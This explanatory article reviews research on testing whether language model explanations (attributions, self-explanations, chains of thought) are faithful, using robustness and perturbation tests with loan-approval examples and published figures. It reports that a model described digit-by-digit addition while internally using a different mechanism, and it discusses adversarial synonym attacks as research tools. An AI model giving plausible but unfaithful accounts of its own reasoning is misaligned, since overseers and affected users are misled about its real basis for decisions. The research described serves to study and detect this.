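# Why it is hard to test the faithfulness of language model explanations by changing the input

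## What does it mean to test whether an explanation is faithful?

An explanation of a language model's output is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at that output. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer or continue text they are given. People now use them in medicine, law and fact-checking, where the reasons for an answer can matter as much as the answer. The models readily give reasons, but it is much harder to establish whether those are the real ones. A common test is to change the input and see how the output or the explanation changes.

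Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve or reject loan applications. One applicant asks to borrow $15,000. She gives her address and writes that she earns $28,000 a year and has worked for the same employer for four years. The model rejects her application, and its explanation cites her low income. That may well be the real reason, but the model may instead have reacted to her postcode and cited low income because that is what people tend to write after a rejection. A loan officer who reads the explanation can't tell which of these happened.

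*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes three common forms of explanation. One is an attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the output. For the loan, it would list the words in the application with their scores, with "$28,000" near the top. Some methods get the scores by deleting words one at a time and recording how much the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each word inside the model.

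A self-explanation is an account in ordinary language that a model gives of its own output, such as "The applicant's income is too low for a loan of this size." A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. In the loan example, the model might divide the income by twelve and estimate the monthly repayment before rejecting the application. The model produces its answer from both the input and the chain of thought, so the chain of thought can influence the decision, while a self-explanation written after the decision cannot. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, count chains of thought as one type of self-explanation. The narrower usage separates the two because a researcher can edit a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes.

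### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, since the judge has no reason to look further.

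*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retells a much smaller case. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, and traced how it adds 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside other components that calculated the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup table. That method also gives the right total, so nothing in the explanation would make a reader suspicious.

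Measurements on attributions support the same conclusion. *ICE* (2026), a paper on statistical tests for explanations, compares how well attributions agree with human judgement with how faithful they are by its own measure. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the correlation between the two had an absolute value below 0.04 for each of three models. This shows that human approval is no substitute for the faithfulness score, but it can't show that the score is right, because the score itself comes from altering the input.

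*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers who study hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, often use "faithfulness" differently, to mean that the output agrees with what the user supplied. A summary can be faithful to a document in that sense even if the model's account of how it wrote the summary is wrong.

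### Why there is no answer key

We can test a translation program by comparing its output with a good human translation, but we have no such reference for explanations of a model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write the correct explanations in advance. A loan officer who would have rejected an applicant for her low income will mark "low income" as the correct explanation, but that is the officer's reason and may not be the model's. If the model rejected a good application for a bad reason, a faithful explanation has to give the bad reason, and a reference list of good reasons would count it as an error.

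Checking whether people make better decisions when they see the explanation doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

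Examining a model's internals may not settle whether its explanation is faithful. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the size of large models and commercial secrecy make it nearly impossible for outsiders to use methods such as gradients. Researchers with access can match an explanation to particular internal signals, but Sun cautions that such a match may cover only part of the computation. Developers also have difficulty testing faithfulness. In its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic concedes that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

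So researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They pick a consequence that should hold if the explanation is faithful, and check whether it does. If it doesn't, they reject the explanation. Passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful one might also pass. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, note that nobody had yet found a condition both necessary and sufficient for faithfulness, and they favour running several necessary tests instead. This is sensible, but a test is necessary only if every faithful explanation would pass it, and claiming that requires an assumption about how models reason.

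### Three assumptions and the tests that rest on them

Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests and found that they relied on three such assumptions. They present the assumptions as a description of what the field was doing and do not endorse them all. They leave the debate over whether the assumptions are valid to later work, but note that the third had already drawn justified criticism.

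The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way. One corollary is that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Another is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. If the explanation works as a rule, such as "reject anyone who earns under $30,000", a researcher can apply it to other applications and count how often its decisions differ from the model's. If it is not a rule, people can read it and try to predict the model's decision.

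The assumption is easy to doubt. If everyone in certain postcodes earns little and everyone elsewhere earns more, a model that relies on postcode and a model that relies on income could agree on every application in the bank's files. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that a present-day language model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs, so it is unclear what "the same predictions" means. Comparing two models does not involve changing the input. Researchers do that because of the other two assumptions.

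The prediction assumption is that, given similar inputs, a model reaches similar decisions exactly when its reasoning is similar. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs that produce similar outputs. The robustness test checks for this. A researcher changes "I earn $28,000 a year" to "My yearly income is $28,000" and confirms that the model still rejects the loan application. Then she compares the explanations. If the attribution ranks income first for the original wording but length of employment first for the new one, the method fails. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola generalised the idea by requiring that explanations change little when the input changes slightly. They measured this with a Lipschitz ratio, the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input.

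Jacovi and Goldberg observe that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One suitable pair of applications is enough to disprove it, but proving it would require checking a very large number of pairs, perhaps everything the model could receive. Manna and Sett base a test on the converse of the assumption. They search for small edits that flip a model's decision, and expect a faithful method to give different explanations for the original and edited versions.

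Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, list robustness and faithfulness as separate properties. They want explanations to be robust because people apply an explanation of one case to others that look similar. On that view, an attribution that shifts from income to employment when the application is reworded is a problem whatever the cause. But the shift shows that at least one of the explanations is unfaithful only if the model reached the same answer in the same way for both wordings. If the rewording led the model to reject the applicant because of her employment instead of her income, both explanations were right and the test penalised the method for being accurate.

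Jacovi and Goldberg's third assumption, the linearity assumption, is that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Its corollary is that a heat map, an attribution displayed as shading over the text, can be faithful under certain circumstances. Since a heat map is meant to show which words matter, researchers can test it by erasing words. They erase the words with the highest scores and expect the decision to change, or erase those with the lowest and expect it to stay the same. Measures called comprehensiveness and sufficiency quantify the results.

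A self-explanation gives no scores, so the researcher runs a perturbation test by changing whatever the explanation names. For the explanation that cited low income, the researcher raises the applicant's income from $28,000 to $80,000 and resubmits the application. If the model still rejects it, the explanation looks unfaithful. Subhash and colleagues reach the same requirement from the applicant's point of view. If the bank tells people what to change in order to get a loan, and they change it, the decision should change too. The researcher can also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the postcode. If the decision flips, that suggests the explanation omitted a factor that mattered.

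The independence part of the assumption can fail even in a simple loan decision. An income of $28,000 may be too low for a loan of $15,000 but enough for one of $500, so how much the income matters depends on the loan amount. If the application also mentions an old unpaid debt serious enough to cause a rejection by itself, raising the income would not change the decision, even though the low income had originally counted against the applicant.

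The perturbation test requires a matched pair of applications, which means that they differ in the tested property and agree in every other property that could affect the output. Changing only the income may not produce a matched pair. If the applicant describes herself as a part-time cashier, an income of $80,000 looks like a mistake or a lie, and the model may reject the new application for that reason. We then couldn't tell from the second rejection whether low income was the reason for the first.

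### Degrees of faithfulness

Most faithfulness tests in 2020 gave a yes-or-no result, usually no. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. A model can reason in more ways than there are short explanations, so for some inputs the explanation must differ from the reasoning, and anyone who looks hard enough will find a counterexample to any method. They called for a graded notion of faithfulness instead, so that researchers could say when a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering, or be dependable only for one group of similar inputs. They left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

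Several later measures treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts in the input that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. Mayne and colleagues score explanations by how much they help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative score means the explanations mislead the observer. The 18 models they examined scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Graded measures can also accommodate the distinction that Zaman and Srivastava (2025) draw between unfaithful and incomplete explanations in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. If the model weighed both income and postcode, the explanation "low income" is accurate but incomplete, and it may omit the factor an applicant considers most important.

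Scoring faithfulness by degree, rather than as pass or fail, places the same demands on the inputs. A robustness score averaged over a thousand reworded applications means little unless the model reasoned in the same way about both versions in each pair, and a perturbation score is only as reliable as the match between the applications it compares. The robustness test therefore depends on whether researchers can recognise pairs that the model reasoned about in the same way, even though they cannot observe its reasoning, and the perturbation test depends on whether they can write well-matched applications.

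## How does a robustness test work?

A robustness test needs one number for how similar two inputs are and another for how similar their explanations are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, combine the two in the Lipschitz ratio, the distance between the explanations divided by the distance between the inputs. They compute it for an input x and each of its neighbours, meaning every input within a small distance ε of x. The largest result is the score:

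L(x) = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the list of importance scores that the explanation method gives for x, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. A low score means explanations change slowly around x.

Suppose a simpler loan model takes only two inputs, the applicant's income and her years of employment, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. For one applicant the attribution is (0.6, 0.1), so income matters most. For a second applicant, whose inputs are a distance of 0.1 from the first's, it is (0.2, 0.5), so employment matters most. The attributions differ by 0.4 in each place, so the distance between them is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. Dividing this by the distance between the inputs, 0.1, gives a score of about 5.7. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't give an ideal value, so the score is only meaningful in comparison with the scores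 of other methods on the same data. The lowest score isn't always the best, because a method that gave every applicant the attribution (0.6, 0.1) would score 0 but reveal nothing about the model.

In one experiment, they searched for the worst neighbour of a photograph of a dog and found a copy that people could hardly tell from the original. The model classified both as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet a gradient-based attribution highlighted markedly different parts of the two pictures. Such a search can try only a limited number of neighbours, so it may miss the true maximum.

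### Why text breaks the ratio

A pixel can be made very slightly brighter, but the smallest edit to a text changes a whole character or word, such as replacing "low" with "modest". If ε is smaller than the smallest possible edit, the text has no neighbours and there is no ratio to compute.

The best mathematical guarantees of robustness don't help here either. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the ratio stays below a fixed limit for two explanation methods. One is SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input. The other is a variant of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Their proof assumes that inputs can vary continuously, but words can't. A researcher could instead add noise to the embeddings,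 the lists of numbers that language models convert words into, but Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, point out that the altered embedding may not correspond to any word.

It's also unclear how to measure the distance between two texts. Suppose rewording "I earn $28,000 a year" as "My yearly income is $28,000" again shifts the attribution by 0.57. The rewording takes five single-word edits, so if distance is the number of edits, the ratio is about 0.11. If distance is measured between the sentences' embeddings and they are 0.1 apart, the ratio is 5.7. A reader who thinks the sentences mean the same would put the distance at zero, and then the ratio has no finite value. Counting edits also makes changing "$28,000" to "$82,000" a smaller change than the rewording, because it takes only one edit, even though it changes the stated income.

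*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) compared embedding distance with human judgement. A person rated 96 edits to multiple-choice questions from 0 to 3, according to how much each edit disturbed the reasoning behind the original answer. The correlation between these ratings and embedding distance was about −0.1. A language model judge, given the same criteria and some worked examples, reached a correlation of 0.89 with the person's ratings. The judge's ratings are therefore the better measure of how people see an edit, but a robustness test needs inputs that the model under study treats as similar. The four models in the study still changed their answers after edits that the judge rated as negligible, often in more than 20% of cases.

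For inputs that can't vary continuously, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compute the same ratio, but only over neighbours that already occur in the dataset. They did this on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by categories, drawing the neighbours from about 600 test cases. This works when there are few categories, because many defendants will then have nearly the same record. It is much less promising for long texts. Yelp reviews in one common dataset average 120 words, and for two reviews of that length to differ in only four words, two customers would have to write the other 116 identically. A larger radius would include more reviews, but they would be about different meals and complaints, so their explanations ought to differ.

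### Stability under synonym swaps

In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) create the neighbours themselves. In their stability test, an altered text counts as a neighbour if at most k words have been replaced with synonyms and the probability that the model gives to its original answer changes by no more than a tolerance τ. They set k at 4, and τ at 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the model.

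A program then looks for the neighbour with the most different explanation. It starts with the word the attribution ranks highest, tries the available synonyms, and keeps whichever one changes the ranking most. Then it moves to the next word, and stops when it has made k swaps or the probability has changed too much. The stability score is the rank correlation between the two rankings of the words, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The score is not divided by the distance between the inputs, so a neighbour with one swap counts the same as a neighbour with four.

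The same paper proposes a criterion called sensitivity, which is closer to a perturbation test. Yin and colleagues add noise to the embeddings of the words that an explanation ranks as important, leave the other words alone, and estimate the smallest amount of noise that changes the model's answer. If the explanation has picked out the right words, a little noise should change the answer, so a lower score is better.

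They applied both criteria, along with the older word-removal measures, to three classification datasets, one each of Yelp reviews, news articles and sentences from film reviews. They took 200 texts from each and explained the decisions of two models, BERT (an early language model) and a BiLSTM (an older type of network). Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score drops when the words ranked most important are removed. These are some of their results for BERT on Yelp.

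| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.511 | 1.260 | 0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.417 | 1.350 | 0.793 |
| VaPGD | 0.285 | 1.022 | 0.832 |
| Random scores | 0.166 | 1.641 | −0.254 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness of all the methods tested on this dataset, but its stability is almost zero. VaPGD, which finds important words by taking many small gradient steps, has the best sensitivity and stability but does poorly on comprehensiveness. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could recommend either method, depending on which one they ran.

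I would not read the table as a victory for VaPGD, though.

 

Yin and colleagues designed this method with the sensitivity criterion in mind, so its success on that criterion is unsurprising. LIME's low stability may also be partly due to chance, because LIME builds each explanation from a random sample of altered texts. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), Burger, Chen and Le report that changing the size of this sample made LIME's explanations of the same text 16% to 28.5% less similar on average. For long film reviews, explanations were especially unstable with fewer than about 4,000 altered texts, and Yin and colleagues used at most 800.

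Some of the synonyms were also poor. "This is a film well worth seeing" became "This is a films well worth staring", and in a news article "billion" became "trillion". In both cases the model's score stayed the same to two decimal places while the word rankings changed a lot. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to tell whether low stability comes from the explanation method or from the model.

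### How the tester's choices affect the verdict

The result of a robustness test depends heavily on the type of edit. Atmakuri and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients on 872 film-review sentences, using RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. They searched for edits that left the model's answer unchanged but substantially altered the attribution. Misspellings did this for 86% of sentences, synonyms for 67%, changes of inflection for 39.5% and deletions for 32%. Misspellings succeeded more often than deletions partly because the researchers misspelled the most important word but deleted the least important ones.

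The number of edits also matters. Atmakuri and colleagues succeeded on only 7% of sentences when they deleted a single word, but on 32% when they let the search continue, deleting three words on average. Raising k or loosening the tolerance can only add neighbours, so a complete search would always find a change at least as large as before.

Atmakuri and colleagues required only that the answer stay the same. Under that rule, a loan model could go from 95% to 55% confident in a rejection and the two applications would still count as similar. Yin and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 on how far the score could move, which would rule this pair out, but their search did not enforce the limit strictly. In two of the BERT examples they print, the score moved by 0.12 and 0.15.

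Both groups looked for the worst case, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, made random edits and counted how often the word ranked most important changed. Across 64,800 cases, it changed 47% of the time for BERT and RoBERTa and 12.5% of the time for four larger language models. When the edits swapped in synonyms or translated the text into German and back, it changed only 2% to 3% of the time for both sets of models. When the edits deleted words, it changed 83% of the time for BERT and RoBERTa and 20% of the time for the larger models, though some of those changes were inevitable because a deleted word can't remain the most important. The results were similar when they counted only cases where the model kept its answer.

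The studies that reported 67% and 3% for synonyms used different attributions and different measures of change, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the difference between worst and average cases. But searching for the worst case does lower scores by itself. Two random rankings should have a correlation of about zero on average, but the random scores in Yin and colleagues' table got −0.254.

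The way a test measures the distance between explanations can matter even more than the edits. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) used LIME to explain how a model classified a patient's description of stomach trouble. They changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". LIME's top six words changed from "heartburn", "eat", "vomit", "choking", "feel" and "lot" to "heartburn", "choking", "puked", "eat", "like" and "pain". The similarity of the two explanations was 0.10 by one measure and 0.90 by another. The first measure compares the lists position by position, so one word that moves up can stop several others from matching. The second measures overlap and gives most weight to the top words, and "heartburn" was far ahead in both lists.

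Burger and colleagues then ran the full test on such descriptions, counting LIME as unstable whenever they could lower the similarity to 50%. They could do so in 100% of cases by the position measure, 98% by plain overlap and 2% by the weighted overlap. The plain overlap figure fell to 8% when they gave partial credit for synonyms, because most of the apparent failures had come from treating words like "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated.

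### Comparing explanations written in prose

With self-explanations, the researcher has to compare two passages of free text, and the number of words they share doesn't reliably show whether they give the same reason. "Her income is too low" gives the same reason as "She doesn't earn enough" without sharing a word with it, but is contradicted by "Her income is not too low", which adds only one word.

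Recent tests still rely heavily on shared words. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. It measures how much the words in their self-explanations overlap, giving more weight to rarer words. When the researchers varied the prompt, explanations of what would have changed the decision often disagreed, even though the decision was the same. Some of that disagreement could be only a difference in wording.

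In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had four language models explain why a shop recommended a product, given the customer's past purchases. They then altered the purchase history, for example by adding random purchases or shuffling the order, and compared the new explanations with the old ones. The average similarity was 0.60 by shared words, 0.48 by shared keywords, 0.38 by shared phrases and 0.71 by length. The models were explaining a recommendation supplied in the prompt rather than their own decisions, but the problem of comparing the texts is the same.

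The combined score hardly depended on the size of the edit. It was 0.533 for the mildest edits and 0.524 for the most severe, which in some tests replaced up to half of the purchases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond to a customer's general preferences. But two explanations might score about 0.53 even with an unchanged history. To find out, the researchers would need to compare several explanations generated from the same history.

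Such a baseline is likely to be well below 1, because the variation between runs that Herrewijnen and colleagues describe affects self-explanations too. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) gives figures for a related task, in which a model answered questions about a scientific paper eight times with the same prompt. The average similarity between its answers was 0.921 for factual questions and 0.551 for questions that called for justifications. A robustness test that ignores this variation will count differences that would have appeared anyway as effects of the edit.

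Asking the model for a number avoids the need to compare texts, but it can also change the test's result. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task and had them report on their own state at every step, with a short label such as "frustrated" and a distress rating from 1 to 7. The models could also use a tool described as restoring them to a neutral state, though it did not make the task possible. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, but their labels showed no significant shift when Szeider sorted them into positive, negative and neutral. The same runs therefore fail the robustness test if it uses the ratings, but not if it uses the labels. Szeider points out that the ratings may have failed because they were unfaithful, or because they accurately tracked an internal state that the tool's description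 had changed.

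## If two similar inputs get the same answer, was the reasoning the same?

A researcher might reword a rejected loan application and find that the model rejects the new version too, but that the attribution method now ranks length of employment as the top factor instead of income. The method then fails the robustness test, even if the model did reject the two versions for different reasons.

To count a change in the explanation against the method, the researcher has to rule out a change in the model's reasoning. Matching answers don't rule it out, because the model could have reached the same answer in different ways. She can't rely on the explanations either, because they are what she is testing. She needs another way to find out how the model reasoned about each version of the input. But if she had one, she could compare the explanations with the reasoning directly and wouldn't need a robustness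 test. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) describes the same circular problem for attributions in general.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this objection to robustness tests in particular. Adversarial attacks, which are small edits chosen to change a model's answer, show that we can't safely assume a model reasons in the same way about two sentences with the same meaning, even though people tend to. When Manna and Sett replaced words in film-review sentences with fairly loose synonyms, the accuracy of a BERT classifier fell from 92% to 11%. If swapping synonyms can change the answer, it can presumably also change the reasoning without changing the answer.

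A shared answer is weak evidence of shared reasoning because a classifier reduces a long calculation to one of a few labels. Ju and colleagues note that on a task with two labels, even random reasoning would produce the same label half the time. Chance agreement is higher when one label is more common. For example, two unrelated procedures that each reject 90% of a bank's applications will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

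Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw part of the problem when they proposed the Lipschitz ratio. They imagined an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, with different noise mattering in different pictures. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise, even though the explanation will then vary from picture to picture. Someone who wants to learn about the objects may prefer an explanation that leaves the noise out. That explanation would do better on a robustness test but be less faithful.

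### A model that shows which words it used

Ju and colleagues wanted to show that a model's reasoning can change while its label stays the same, so they needed evidence about reasoning that didn't come from an attribution method. They built a two-stage model. An extractor selects some of the words in a text, and a classifier chooses a label from those words alone, without access to the extractor's internal numbers. If the extractor selects different words for two versions of a text, the classifier must have based its two answers on different information.

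They trained the model on SST-2, where the task is to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The extractor kept 20% of the words on SST-2 and 40% on MNLI. SST-2 sentences average 19 words, so the classifier usually saw about four. The classifier was right 85.6% of the time on SST-2 and about 66% of the time on MNLI.

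The researchers then attacked the model with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms. TextFooler normally looks for swaps that change the label, but they had it look for swaps that kept the label and changed the selected words as much as possible. They scored the overlap between the two selections from 0 to 1, counting a word and its synonym as the same.

With 10% of the words changed, the average overlap on SST-2 was 0.32, and in 31.8% of cases the two selections had no words in common. With 20% changed, the average overlap fell to 0.18 and the share with no words in common rose to 50.5%. On MNLI, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.52. So two sentences can have nearly the same meaning and get the same label even though the classifier used entirely different words to label them.

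The search was for the worst case, and the paper has no comparable figure for ordinary rewordings, so the result doesn't show that half of all rewordings change a model's reasoning. The design also exaggerates the effect. An extractor that can keep only a few words may have to choose between "dull" and "tedious" when a review uses both, and a small edit could change which one it keeps. An ordinary language model reads the whole sentence and can use both words.

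The selected words may not reveal the reasoning, either. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) points out that a powerful enough extractor can make the decision itself and encode it in the words it selects. It might select "film" for reviews it classifies as negative and "movie" for those it classifies as positive. An extractor with several signals for the same decision could select different words for two sentences even if it classified both in the same way. The classifier could also use the same words differently, which is why Ju and colleagues treat similar selections as necessary but not sufficient for similar reasoning.

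The experiment therefore shows that the prediction assumption has exceptions, but not how common they are in current language models. The exceptions are still a serious problem for robustness tests, because the assumption was mainly used to disprove faithfulness with a single pair of inputs, and a single pair isn't enough if it might be an exception.

### When the explanation ought to change

Manna and Sett avoid the problem by testing only pairs in which the edit changed the model's answer. They call an explanation adversarially sensitive if it changes too. Inferring from different answers that the reasoning differed is safer than inferring from similar answers that it was the same, as robustness tests do, because a fixed calculation can't give two different results unless something in it differed.

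Their measure runs from 0, when an attribution ranks the words identically before and after the attack, to 1, when it reverses the ranking. Unrelated rankings would score about 0.5. For BERT on SST-2, under the synonym attack, LIME scored 0.74 and plain gradients 0.17. SHAP, which averages how much the output changes when a word is added to different combinations of the other words, scored 0.71. Manna and Sett conclude that plain gradients are not sensitive enough.

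Even when the answer changes, the change in the calculation may be too small to belong in an explanation. For example, a rewording might lower the probability of rejection from 51% to 49% while income remains the main consideration. Manna and Sett reduce this risk by keeping only edited texts for which the model gave its new answer a probability above 70%.

The high scores may also be partly due to how attributions work. Attributions rate each word by its importance to whichever answer the model gave. If there are only two answers, a word that counts towards one counts equally against the other, so a method that gives both positive and negative values could reverse its ranking when the answer flips, even if the model still weighs every word as before. This would fit the lower scores on a dataset with four labels, where LIME got 0.64 and SHAP 0.62. Random rankings would score about 0.5, far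 above plain gradients, so a high score is poor evidence of faithfulness.

### Separating the model from the method

Researchers can measure some of a method's instability without editing the input. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each of several methods 50 times on the same record with the same model, so any differences came from the method's own random sampling. On two of their four datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical scores every time, and LIME's rankings were less reliable than SHAP's for every record they tested. The datasets were tables rather than text, but the same procedure would work for a loan application. If rewording the application shifts LIME's attribution no more than running LIME again does, LIME's random sampling is enough to explain the shift. If rewording shifts the attribution more, the cause could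 still be either the model or the method.

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tested whether unstable explanations come from the model or the explanation method. They chose LIME and two versions of SHAP because these methods use only the model's output probabilities. Noise added to those probabilities affects only the explanation method, since the model has already produced its output, while noise added to the input affects both. Across three models and four datasets, noise in the probabilities did not change the explanations' word rankings, but noise in the input made the rankings less and less alike. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is the more likely source of the instability.

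They support this with a simulation of LIME's arithmetic. The condition number, which measures how much a calculation can magnify small errors, was below 7 for sentences of 20 words. They cite 30 as the level at which to worry.

The main result is surprising because the rankings didn't change even though the noise had a variance of up to 1, which is very large for probabilities between 0 and 1. One possible reason is that all the altered copies of a text received the same noise. That would have shifted and stretched every probability in the same way, preserving the ranking however fragile the method was. The experiment also leaves out gradient-based methods, which use the model's internals.

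In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved that several methods give stable explanations for smooth models, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' conclusion. In the simplest case, if the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two nearby inputs, SHAP's explanations change by at most 2L√d times that distance, where d is the number of input features.

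For the two-input loan model, d = 2 and the limit is about 2.8L. The model's attributions had a ratio of about 5.7, so if SHAP had produced them, L would have to be at least 2. In that case the model's output could change at least twice as fast as its inputs, and the high ratio would reflect the model as much as SHAP.

None of this helps with self-explanations, because the same model gives the answer and writes the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test for that case by Wiegreffe and colleagues, who add increasing amounts of noise to the input and check whether the answer and the explanation get worse at the same noise levels. They judge the explanation by its simulatability, measured here by how much it helps a second model predict the right answer. This test doesn't penalise an explanation for changing when the answer becomes unstable too. But noise that makes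 the input unreadable could make both worse at the same levels, even if the explanation didn't describe the reasoning.

### Choosing pairs more carefully

Requiring the same probabilities is stricter than requiring the same label, but two inputs can still meet this requirement for different reasons. It excludes pairs in which the model's confidence changed sharply, while the two photographs of a dog would still pass. When there are only two possible answers, the probabilities amount to a single number, and a model can reach 95% because of a low income in one case and a short employment history in another. A language model gives a probability to every word or word fragment it could produce next, so matching them all is much more demanding, but many of those probabilities concern how to phrase the answer rather than why to give it.

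Ju and colleagues suggest excluding answers in which the model has little confidence because, they argue, its reasoning is more random when it is uncertain. That would remove many pairs in which the labels agree by luck, but not pairs in which the model is confident for two different reasons. Manna and Sett's attacks produced new answers with probabilities above 70%, so high confidence doesn't mean that a small edit didn't change the model's reasoning.

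They also suggest hardening the model, for example through adversarial training, in which developers train it on attacked texts. A model that resists attacks on its answers might also reason more consistently. But *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) found that ordinary adversarial training sometimes made attributions for the original and attacked texts differ more, although a training method proposed in the paper made them more consistent. The researchers measured consistency with Integrated Gradients and LIME, so these results depend on the kind of method that a robustness test is supposed to check.

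Even successful hardening would produce a different model. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that adversarial training fundamentally changes the representations a model learns and can make explanations less accurate outside image classification. If a bank wants to know whether it can trust explanations of its loan model, it learns little from testing a hardened version.

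A researcher with access to a model's internal states can compare them for the two inputs. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to separate two classes of points, then moved some of the points slightly. The moved points kept their labels, but the internal states for some of them were close to those typical of the other class. Agarwal and colleagues argue that explanations should differ in such cases. They therefore divide the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the internal state, instead of by the change in the input. An explanation that changes a lot gets a good score if the internal state changed a lot too. For researchers without internal access, they propose dividing by the change in the model's raw output scores.

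This is an improvement because it no longer requires the reasoning to be the same for both inputs, but it instead assumes that distance between internal states measures difference in reasoning. Rewording a sentence is enough to change the internal states, and much of that change may not affect the decision. A small change in the states might also be the one that affects it. The researcher also has to choose which layer of the network to compare.

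Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two such processes. The exact calculations for two different texts will almost always differ, so "the same reasoning" has to mean the same at some coarser level, such as "relied mainly on income". Researchers have not agreed on that level.

### Pairs that are provably alike

Kindermans and colleagues avoided these difficulties for one kind of edit. They added the same constant to every input and built a second network that cancels the constant.

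Suppose a loan model takes an applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, and its first step multiplies the income by 2 and subtracts 1. An income of 0.6 gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If the scale is changed to run from −1 to 0, the same income becomes −0.4, and a second network that adds 1 instead of subtracting it also gets 2 × (−0.4) + 1 = 0.2. In general, if w is the list of weights, b the number added at the first step and m the constant shift in the input, the second network uses b − w·m in place of b. Every later step receives the same numbers in both networks, so the rest of the calculation is identical.

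One common attribution method multiplies each input by its gradient. If the later steps pass the 0.2 on unchanged, the method gives income a score of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in the first network and 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8 in the second. Income seems to raise the output in one network and lower it in the other, although nothing about the decision has changed.

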